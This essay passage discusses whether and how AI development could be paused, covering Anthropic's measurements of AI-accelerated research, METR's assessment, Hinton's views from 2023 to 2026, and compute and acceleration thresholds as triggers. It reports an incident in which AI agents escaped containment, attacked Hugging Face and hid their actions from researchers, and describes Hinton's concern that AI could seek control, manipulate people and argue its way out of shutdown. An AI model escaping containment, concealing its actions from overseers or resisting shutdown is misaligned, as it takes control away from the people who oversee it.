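where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that coding used to take. The result barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. It does depend on whether a line of code is worth as much as before. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial wrote more lines per task when they could use AI, by a rough central estimate of 1.83 times. With that correction, eight times as much code shrinks to 4.4 times, and a more detailed version of the model puts the increase in research output at between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's own best guess is about 2.5. He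 says that some of his colleagues disagree, and that only Claude has checked the mathematics.

### Three tests of research skill

The remaining evidence concerns research, where, according to the essay, people still have an advantage. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

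The number 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Favaro and Clark warn against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing the models with each other and with a person on the same task is sounder, and shows a very large improvement at a task with a fixed goal and a precise score.

The second test gave Claude more freedom. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent means the strong model performs only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent means it performs as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23 per cent after roughly a week. The agents scored 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work, which used about $18,000 of compute.

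The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents also worked many more hours than the two researchers. The experiment is good evidence that cheap machine labour can search thoroughly for a high score, but weaker evidence about whether Claude would have known that this problem was worth solving.

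The third test comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic's researchers reviewed real working sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a person had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the person had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the person's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time.

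The human had done badly at these moments. On a separate set of 127 moments where the person's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If both figures hold generally, a model that replaced the researcher at every step would do better more often than not only if researchers went wrong at more than about two thirds of the steps. That seems unlikely for skilled people. The improvement between models is still informative, and a company could gain a lot from a model that only spots detours.

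### Three futures and the slowest step

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures based on these trends. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because models never acquire the judgement of a great researcher or because chips and electricity run short. They think this is unlikely because none of the curves they measure has begun to flatten. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development while people continue to choose the directions and judge the results. They think Anthropic is probably heading this way. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and progress depends only on the available compute and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods.

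How fast the second future would be depends on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. It holds that speeding up part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI made 90 per cent of the work 50 times faster, the whole would become about 8.5 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 10 times faster as long as people did the remaining tenth at their old pace. Anthropic has already met this limit. As Claude wrote more code, human review of it became a bottleneck, and employees now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

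But the strictest version of the law does not fit Anthropic's figures. If coding took half of a researcher's time, and every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, infinitely fast coding could at most double the number of projects. As Kwa points out, it could then at most double the amount of code too, but code output rose eightfold. Either researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work, or much of the new code has little value.

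Amdahl's law matters to the case for a pause because the slow human steps are also where people check what AI is doing, and a company under competitive pressure will want to remove those steps. Anthropic has started to do this by having an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they go in. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so the change may well improve quality. But each time AI takes over such a step, the company moves from the second future towards the third.

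Even in the third future, some things would stay slow. Favaro and Clark note that greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward. They worry about the combination of a very fast laboratory and slow institutions. In rare cases, today's models behave in ways their developers did not intend. If such models built their successors, the faults might become more frequent and harder to understand until people lost control. Favaro and Clark also allow that the models might be aligned well enough to solve the problem themselves, or wise enough to stop.

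### Internal data and METR's assessment

Sceptics in June 2026 had two main objections to this diagnosis: nobody outside Anthropic could check the data, and nobody had shown that an AI system could improve itself without people. Favaro and Clark had anticipated the second objection. They conceded that today's methods might never produce good judgement about which problems to work on, but argued that great new ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that. On their account, AI can speed up its own development considerably without having a brilliant idea, although Amdahl's law would then limit the gain.

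METR partly answered the first objection in November with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on access that no outsider had in June. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

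METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measure, a capability index that Anthropic calculates from many tests, has grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

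*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the faster pace. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. This finding bears most directly on recursive self-improvement and is the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

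Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a steady trend with a single jump when Mythos appeared. He thinks this interpretation no longer works once Anthropic's internal models are included.

In one case, Anthropic's public statement was more reassuring than its private one, although critics had suspected the company of exaggerating. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the real figure was higher. The difference is small, but it gives outsiders a reason to want inspection whether they suspect the company of exaggerating or of playing things down.

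If METR is right about the overall pace, AI must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, offers a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress also comes from larger training runs, so she calculates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In July, Kwa had used a simpler formula, by which a speed-up of 3.5 times would be enough to double progress. Such estimates depend heavily on how much of AI progress one attributes to labour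 and how much to compute.

Doubling the pace is still far from a system that builds its successor alone. Whether that acceleration leads to such a system depends on bottlenecks, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how much weight that extrapolation deserves.

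Faster AI research is not necessarily more dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, though METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The internal data and METR's work both support the claim that AI is accelerating AI research, but neither measures whether faults would grow from one generation of models to the next. Favaro and Clark say they are least certain about that question.

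## What Hinton said about stopping in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton shared many of the fears behind the 2023 letter but rejected the pause it called for. He did not propose a moratorium that year. He came closest in one remark to the *New York Times*, and within days of its publication he was telling other interviewers that nobody could stop the technology. Later commentary often confuses his fears with support for a pause. For example, Enrique Dans, a business professor who argues that a pause will never happen, describes Hinton as having proposed a moratorium.

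### The dangers he named and why he changed his mind

Hinton's most immediate worry was misinformation. He expected AI-generated text and pictures to leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, notes that fake images of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket had spread online a few weeks earlier. Hinton also thought AI would take away "drudge work" and perhaps much more, and he could not see how to keep bad actors from misusing it. At EmTech Digital, he mentioned people who would want to build robot soldiers.

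Hinton also feared the machines themselves. According to Brown, he argued in the same talk that someone would sooner or later give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards whatever they had been told to achieve. Such a system would soon find that having more control helps with almost any goal, and might pursue it to excess. Having read every novel and all of Machiavelli, it could manipulate people into operating machinery for it. Hinton told CNN that there were very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

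For most of his career, Hinton had believed that computer models were weaker than the brain and that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. The large language models of 2022 and 2023 changed his mind. They had far fewer connections than a brain, yet by his estimate they held a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. Copies of a model can also share what they learn because their connections are identical, so the changes training makes in one can be copied directly to the others. A physicist, by contrast, has to teach quantum mechanics to each student slowly. And if the hardware fails, another machine can run the same model. In March 2023, Hinton told CBS that he expected general-purpose AI in 20 years or less, down from his recent estimate of 20 to 50.

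Hinton's account of shared learning fits training better than everyday use, since a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while customers talk to it. The advantage is still real, and no pause would remove it, because it comes from running a mind on digital hardware. Someone who worries about this has reason to care more about whether people can control the resulting system than about when training resumes.

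### Five days of interviews

In the *Times* on 1 May, Hinton said that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Of his remarks, this one sounds most like a call for a pause. Metz's *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* introduced him as the newest member of a "growing chorus of critics" who thought the industry was racing toward danger. Many of those critics had signed the March letter, so readers could easily assume Hinton agreed with it.

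The next day CNN asked Hinton about the letter. "I don't think we can stop the progress," he said, as Korn reports in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*. He said he had not signed it because people in China would carry on if people in America stopped. At EmTech Digital on 3 May he said that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it to happen. He argued that Google had to compete with Microsoft, and the United States with China, and that AI was too useful in fields such as medicine for people to give it up.

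He was blunter with Reuters that week, in a story that Carrier Management (2023) republished. He shared the signatories' concern about an existential threat but disagreed with pausing research, which he called "utterly unrealistic". He wanted people to work very hard, with a lot of resources, on finding out what could be done. *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) quotes his tweet of 5 May, in which he wrote that development should continue because the possible benefits were so large, but that "comparable resources" should go into making it safe.

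Hinton also told the *Times* that he thought the race would not stop without some kind of global regulation. He said such regulation might be impossible because, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody could tell whether a company or a country was working on AI in secret. A pause would look less unrealistic if inspectors learned to detect secret training runs, and Anthropic's 2026 essay rests on the hope that they can.

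Hinton did say at EmTech Digital that countries ought to be able to work together to prevent an AI takeover, because it would be bad for all of them. That argument doesn't extend to misuse, where one government may gain from something that harms another.

### Whether he contradicted himself

Most of these statements are consistent with each other, because a person can believe that companies ought to wait and also expect that they won't. Hinton made this distinction himself when he called stopping rational but expecting it naive. "Utterly unrealistic" is also a judgement about feasibility.

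The tweet is harder to fit in, because there Hinton wrote about what people *should* do. If the benefits are a reason to continue, stopping might be a mistake even if every country agreed to it. The tweet and the remark in the *Times* might be consistent if "scale up" means training larger models and "develop" means all work on AI. Companies could then go on finding medical uses for GPT-4 without building anything bigger. But the 2023 letter asked for almost exactly that. Hinton told CNN that the petition was about stopping work on AI, which is much more than it requested, and this misdescription may explain some of his disagreement with it. His point about China also applies to the narrower request.

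Hinton may also have been speaking loosely, or his emphasis may have shifted. He talked to the *Times* in late April and wrote the tweet after a week of interviews.

Hinton's comments about his own career show a similar tension. He told the *Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. By calling this an excuse, he seemed to admit that an act can be wrong even if someone else would have done it. His argument about China has the same form as the excuse, with countries in place of scientists. He did not apply the same doubt to the pause in 2023, though he came close to doing so three years later.

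### A condition on knowledge

Taken alone, Hinton's remark in the *Times* describes a halt that depends on what developers know, whereas the 2023 signatories set a minimum term of six months, and Favaro and Clark made Anthropic's halt depend on what its rivals do.

If nobody had learned how to control a more powerful model after six months, a lab that had followed the letter's central request could start training again. However, the signatories also wrote, as a general principle, that powerful systems should wait until people are confident that the risks are manageable. By Hinton's standard, the lab would have to keep waiting. If researchers solved the control problem in the second month, he would have no further reason to hold the lab back. If every rival kept training, Anthropic's promise would not apply, but Hinton's reason for waiting would still hold, because a competitor's recklessness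 does not make a lab's own model easier to control.

Hinton left the condition vague. On a literal reading, a lab could meet it by discovering that control is impossible, which can't be what he meant. He also did not say who would judge whether the developers had understood enough, or on what evidence. These gaps would matter more in a policy proposal than they do in a remark by a scientist who said repeatedly that he had no solution.

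Hinton thought companies should not build larger models until they knew whether they could control them, but he rejected the moratorium that had been proposed. He said in May 2023, much as Dans does now, that stopping might well be sensible but wouldn't happen. He is therefore not an example of the idealism that Dans criticises, as he would be if he had proposed a moratorium.

### What he has signed and said since

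Later that month Hinton did sign a public statement, a single sentence that called for treating the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority. Fortune (2023) described the signatories as calling for urgent regulation, but the sentence contains no request to halt anything. Sam Altman signed it too, and OpenAI went on building larger models. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said his main mission was to warn people how dangerous AI could be.

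He went further in October 2025, when he signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The statement called for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. From this date on, it is correct to say that Hinton has called for a halt. But this halt has no fixed term and concerns a kind of system that did not exist, whereas the 2023 letter would have stopped the next round of training. The requirement of a scientific consensus on control is close to what he had told the *Times*, but it gives some indication of who has to be convinced.

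Hinton's comments in the autumn of 2026 followed an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called on 12 September for the industry to slow down. Hinton told Australian radio that the warning was sensible. He said nobody knew whether people could keep control of systems smarter than themselves, and that it would be foolish to build them until someone solved that problem (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). In a podcast interview on 6 October, he gave Amodei's plan an A, and an A+ for the courage to publish it. The fullest account of the interview is in Chinese (虎嗅网, 2026, *Hinton最新访谈*). He still thought AI development would not stop, and he rejected the choice between racing ahead and halting as unrealistic, because some companies and countries would be willing to slow down and others would not.

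Jack Clark had compared Anthropic's position to driving a car without a brake pedal. Hinton used the same comparison to say that he wants regulation to work as the steering wheel. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports that he considered the labs' support for a slowdown better than nothing but not good enough, and wanted the government to have independent evaluators test the models. He compared this to medicines, where a company must show that a drug is safe before selling it. He thought governments had perhaps a year or two to set this up.

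A rule of that kind is a conditional halt for each product, and it puts the burden of proof where Hinton had put it in 2023. But approval before release would not have prevented the attack in one of Hinton's own examples, because the AI agents involved were not yet on sale. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They worked together to hide what they were doing from the researchers. Hinton said in the podcast that a model stored as a file does nothing, and that the danger begins when a company runs it to test it.

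He has backed other measures that come closer to this problem. On 13 October, he and about 400 other scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, published a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of hacking and to record failures. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the request, which does not include a pause. He also supported a proposal in Congress to require leading companies to let in independent safety experts, because the public had learned of the Hugging Face attack only through employees who spoke up. He thought less of a separate bill for an emergency shutdown mechanism, telling CNN that a superintelligent system could talk people out of using it. ZN.ua's *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює, треба, щоб ШІ «любив нас більше за себе»* covers the interview.

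Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has attacked the basis of all these warnings. He said Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent risk of human extinction from AI within decades was "not grounded on science". Hinton partly concedes the point. He told the Australian interviewer that such estimates rested on instinct, and that the honest range lay well above 1 per cent and well below 99. He answered Huang that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The comparison is effective against complacency, but it implies that people should not develop AI, and Hinton has mostly said that they will do so whatever he advises. He told the podcast's host that he had used GPT to run experiments within minutes on an algorithm he first studied 30 years ago, and that young people who refuse to use such tools are making a mistake.

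By November Hinton sounded closer to the people who want to stop. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’*, whose headline quotes him, reports his view that it may take a serious accident before governments regulate AI properly. Later that month he discussed Anthropic with Channel 4 News. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, writes that Hinton was glad the company talked about the dangers, but was not convinced that it should press on in case China got there first. He asked whether to join a relatively careful company and hope that it wins, or "just try and slow everything down anyway". Kennedy has no doubt that Hinton prefers the second.

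Hinton did not sign the letter in 2023 because he expected China to keep developing AI, and he took this as a reason not to ask Americans to stop. In 2026, when Anthropic gave the same expectation as a reason to keep going, he no longer accepted that reasoning. The two positions are compatible, because one can expect China to continue and still deny that this justifies racing it.

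## What would stop, what would start the pause and what would end it

A pause has a scope (the work that must stop), a trigger (the event or measurement that starts it) and a release condition (what must be true before the work resumes). If any of these is vague, each party can follow the agreement as it understands it and still accuse the others of cheating.

The 2023 signatories dealt with scope, trigger and release, though not always clearly. Favaro and Clark left most of this open in 2026:

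| Text | Scope | Trigger | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | None needed: stop "immediately" | At least six months, used to write shared safety protocols |
| Hinton in the *New York Times*, May 2023 | Scaling the technology up further | None needed: the condition already applied | Developers understand whether they can control it |
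| 2026 essay | "Frontier AI development", without a definition | Not specified | Not specified, though the aim is to let society and alignment research "keep up" |

### GPT-4 as the limit

Developers can't test a model before training it, so "more powerful than GPT-4" is hard to apply in advance. The Future of Life Institute suggested a limit on computation but never gave a number. Such a limit would be more practical, because developers plan the computation before training and would know whether they could start.

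Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run. It rates the estimate as low-precision. Suppose the labs had adopted that figure as the limit.

A limit on the number of operations would have stopped a larger but weaker model, because the count doesn't measure quality. Epoch AI lists three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP each. Any of them that passed 2.1 × 10^25 would have broken the rule, although a video generator cannot write software or answer questions about chemistry. A language model that passed the limit would have broken it too, even if it was badly designed and wasted its computation.

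A pause based on training compute would not have covered a model that was more capable than GPT-4 but trained with less compute. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that one of Meta's Llama 3 models was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of GPT-4's figure, but had test scores typical of a model trained with about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o4-mini, were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and are much better than GPT-4 at mathematics, partly because they do more computation for each answer.

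Raising the limit would not have solved this. GPT-5 took less training compute than its weaker predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, which counts only the final run. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A limit on final runs would not cover those experiments, which are a large part of why a smaller run can produce a better model.

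Further training of an existing model is the hardest case because GPT-4 is already exactly at the limit. If a developer must count all the computation a model has ever received, any extra training takes GPT-4 over the limit. That would rule out the safety training that the Future of Life Institute wanted labs to do during the pause. If each run counts separately, a developer could reach a total of 10^26 FLOP in five permitted runs of 2 × 10^25.

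Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts a refined model together with its base, so the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its base, DeepSeek-V3, are one entry. This is sensible for statistics, but a pause that used the same rule would have exempted the training that turned V3 into R1. Discussions of the European Union's AI Act pointed to a compromise: counting a refined model as new only if the refinement significantly changes its risk. Someone would then have to judge the risk, which counting operations was meant to avoid.

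By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Fourteen of them, from seven companies, two of them Chinese, have estimates above GPT-4's. The largest estimate is for xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times GPT-4's. Another eight models have no published estimate, and several of them probably passed GPT-4 as well.

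The number must be much higher now. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. That threshold is nearly five times GPT-4's estimated training compute. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

Many of these figures are guesses. When a company publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI often estimates its training compute from test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it knew and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. An estimate equal to GPT-4's figure could therefore easily mean anything from 1 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The method is also circular for this purpose, because it infers compute from ability when compute was supposed to be the proxy for ability. An enforceable limit would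 need the companies' own records.

A crude limit might have been good enough for a six-month pause in 2023, because very few companies could exceed it and methods would not have improved much before it expired. A longer pause would have needed a different definition. Over time, better methods let developers build the most capable models while staying under a fixed limit, and falling costs bring more ordinary models above it.

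### Candidate triggers

Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but they specified none of these. They proposed designing triggers, and the data Anthropic published in their essay can be used to test some candidates.

The simplest trigger is a score on a public benchmark, because anyone with access to a model can repeat the test. However, models quickly reach the top of a benchmark's scale, and it then cannot measure further progress. SWE-bench tests whether a model can turn a real bug report into a fix that passes the software project's own tests. Scores rose from low single digits to the top of the scale in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, scores rose from about 20 per cent to the top in fifteen months.

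A trigger of 50 per cent on CORE-Bench would have started a pause when models could repeat half of other people's experiments, which is far easier than designing their own successors. A trigger of 100 per cent might never start one, because benchmarks contain faulty questions and scores often level off slightly below 100. METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete has no maximum score, but Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, was already near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. A company that did not want to pause could also stay below a trigger by neglecting the tested skills in training.

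The share of work done by AI looks closer to the danger Favaro and Clark described. But the essay's figure for Claude, more than 80 per cent, covers only merged code, while the company's leaders had put the share at 90 per cent or more by including scripts and experimental code. If a treaty had set the trigger at 85 per cent, Anthropic could have argued that it had not reached it, and a rival could have quoted Anthropic's leaders to show that it had. Also, once AI writes nearly all the code, the share can hardly rise further, even if research keeps getting faster.

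Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks is a better measure of what it can do without help. The rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. But another Claude grades each session, and the rate also changes when Anthropic's employees give Claude different kinds of work. Few rivals would agree to stop because of results graded by Anthropic's own model.

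A measured speed-up in AI progress is the most direct candidate for starting the pause, since recursive self-improvement would appear as progress that keeps accelerating. Anthropic has had such a threshold in its scaling policy for some time, and in November 2026 the company announced that it had met the threshold.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Under the July 2026 edition of the policy, Anthropic could meet the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, meaning twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that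 automation accounts for much of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress would accelerate further if the trend continued.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, which multiplies the effective size of training by 3 × 3 = 9. A company moving at double speed would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81 in a year, and one moving at *k* times the normal rate would multiply it by 9^*k*.

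Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a *k* of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the policy's example, that means growth of about 76 times a year instead of 81. No existing measurement can distinguish these two rates. The interval around METR's November estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, corresponds to growth of between 27 and 470 times a year in the same example.

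METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Brinsa adds that METR would have preferred the public to read "roughly two" instead of less than two. That wording would have described the evidence more fairly. But a trigger must be either met or not met, and small choices of wording matter a lot when the measurement is this close to the threshold.

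Anthropic's position changed in the documents for its stock market listing. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which followed on 10 November, contains the company's determination that it had met the threshold, as Zinner reports. Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, because the determination was about the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

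A company has good reason to act on expectations instead of waiting for test scores. By the time the scores show faster progress, the research behind them is finished and the next round is under way, so a decision based on them will always come late.

The disadvantage is that nobody outside Anthropic can check what it expects. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them. Even full access might not have settled the matter, because METR found much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR had access only because Anthropic invited it in.

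Meeting the threshold did not start a pause, although crossing one could have done so under the first version of the policy. Under the current policy, once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems search for suspicious behaviour by people or models, test alignment more systematically, and strengthen its internal attempts to break its own safeguards. It also promises to publish risk reports with outside review.

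The announcement may still bring Anthropic closer to having to delay, because its two remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which include any model that crosses this threshold. Anthropic has not said that any current model qualifies, but one of the promises, which applies when Anthropic is clearly in the lead, also covers a model it is about to develop. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether these promises apply.

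A joint pause would need a more robust trigger. If each company could start the pause by announcing that it expected a speed-up, a company falling behind would be tempted to do so, and the leader to keep its forecasts private. A trigger based on an observed speed-up would be easier to audit but would come late. Setting it well below the level that causes concern would reduce the harm from the delay. The July policy likewise notes that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences.

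### Stopping early or waiting for evidence

People who agree that AI development should pause at some point disagree about when. Some would wait until AI reaches roughly human level. They argue that earlier models are not catastrophically dangerous and that more advanced ones would be more useful for safety research during the pause. An early pause also uses up political support. If it proved unnecessary, or mainly let less careful competitors catch up, governments might refuse to pause again when the danger was real.

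*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) gives several reasons for stopping sooner. An AI that can do most jobs as well as a skilled person would be worth so much money that the industry would lobby hard against stopping. An AI able to speed up safety research could also speed up efforts to make AI more powerful, probably by more, because progress in capability is easier to measure. It could also make the pause harder to enforce, because secret projects become much harder to find if one person in a garage with a good model can do work that once took a team of specialists.

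He is also sceptical of plans for a careful company to build up a lead and use it for safety work at the last moment. The company would then have to choose between certainly losing profit and risking a catastrophe, and he doubts that it could judge the risk honestly. Anthropic was in a similar position in some respects in November 2026, when it had to interpret ambiguous evidence about acceleration while preparing to sell shares to the public.

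Dickens himself gives the best reply to his argument. The public already dislikes AI, and if people start losing their jobs to it, they may demand a pause strongly enough to overcome the economic pressure against one. He hopes this will happen but doesn't think it is a reason to delay.

Both groups are partly right, because the value of a pause depends on how likely it is and how much good it does. If waiting makes a pause twice as useful but only a third as likely, waiting is a mistake. Events since 2023 give some evidence about the likelihood. When the letter appeared, no publicly known model had been trained with more compute than GPT-4, and a pause needed the agreement of very few companies. Two years later, seven companies in two countries had trained models with more. Agreement has therefore become harder to organise, although the labs' leaders are now much more willing to discuss it.

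Those who wanted to wait in 2023 can fairly say that the models which followed GPT-4 caused no global catastrophe, and argue that a pause then would have come too early. Their conclusion is weaker, because one purpose of the pause was to write safety rules and build institutions before anyone needed them, and in 2026 Favaro and Clark were still asking for much of that work to begin.

The November filing weakens the case for waiting for strong evidence. Anthropic knows more about its own research than anyone else, yet it admits that it noticed an acceleration only afterwards. Negotiating a pause would take more time after the evidence arrived. Dickens concedes in a footnote that by the time governments have agreed on a pause, "as soon as possible" may already mean human-level AI.

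### Ending a pause

The 2023 letter set a minimum of six months and no maximum. The Future of Life Institute wanted the labs and independent experts to use the time to write safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", with outside auditors supervising the work. Criminal courts use that standard for guilt, and it is very hard to meet for a technology whose inner workings its developers poorly understand. The institute cited the OECD's AI principles as a precedent, but these only require that systems pose no "unreasonable" safety risk. A system can meet that requirement and still leave plenty of reasonable doubt about its safety.

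The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, was a better model for the Future of Life Institute. Scientists had halted certain experiments because of possible hazards. At the conference, they and government experts prohibited some of these experiments and wrote safety rules for others, and work resumed under those rules. In 2023, the AI labs had no such meeting planned to set terms for resuming work, and they were competing for customers.

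A release condition that depends on safety research prevents a restart before anyone has learned anything, but the pause may then last for years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has a serious objection to a long pause. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a book about Hassabis, quotes him imagining a ten-year moratorium. Chips and data centres would keep improving, and by the time the moratorium ended, a clever programmer in a parent's garage would own a computer as powerful as a data centre. Hassabis thought the race would then be far worse. The few leading developers now all know each other, but after the moratorium everyone would be "beholden to random actors".

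Hardware has been improving fast. Lee (2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*) calculates that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs in a month. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 by the end of 2027. If a two-year pause allowed data center construction to continue, the largest site could therefore have about ten times as much capacity when the pause ended.

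Training a model in a garage is less plausible if only hardware improves. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. Investment accounts for a factor of about 3, and better chips and longer runs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. At that rate, a given run would become roughly 70 times cheaper over ten years. A model that costs $30 million to train today would then cost a little over $400,000, which is too much for most garage developers but affordable for thousands of companies.

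Better methods could make a much larger difference. If they became three times as efficient every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, ten years would cut the cost by a further factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, and the same model would cost less than ten dollars. This is a crude extrapolation, and researchers would probably find improvements more slowly if they could not test them in large runs. But it suggests that Hassabis's objection depends more on what researchers are allowed to do during a pause than on chips. The 2023 letter would have allowed most research on better methods.

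The objection is much weaker against a short pause because, on the same assumptions, the cost of a run would fall by only about half in six months. A pause also does not make AI more advanced on the day it ends than it would have been without one. But it can replace several small steps with one large one, which leaves people less time to find the faults in each generation of models before the next arrives.

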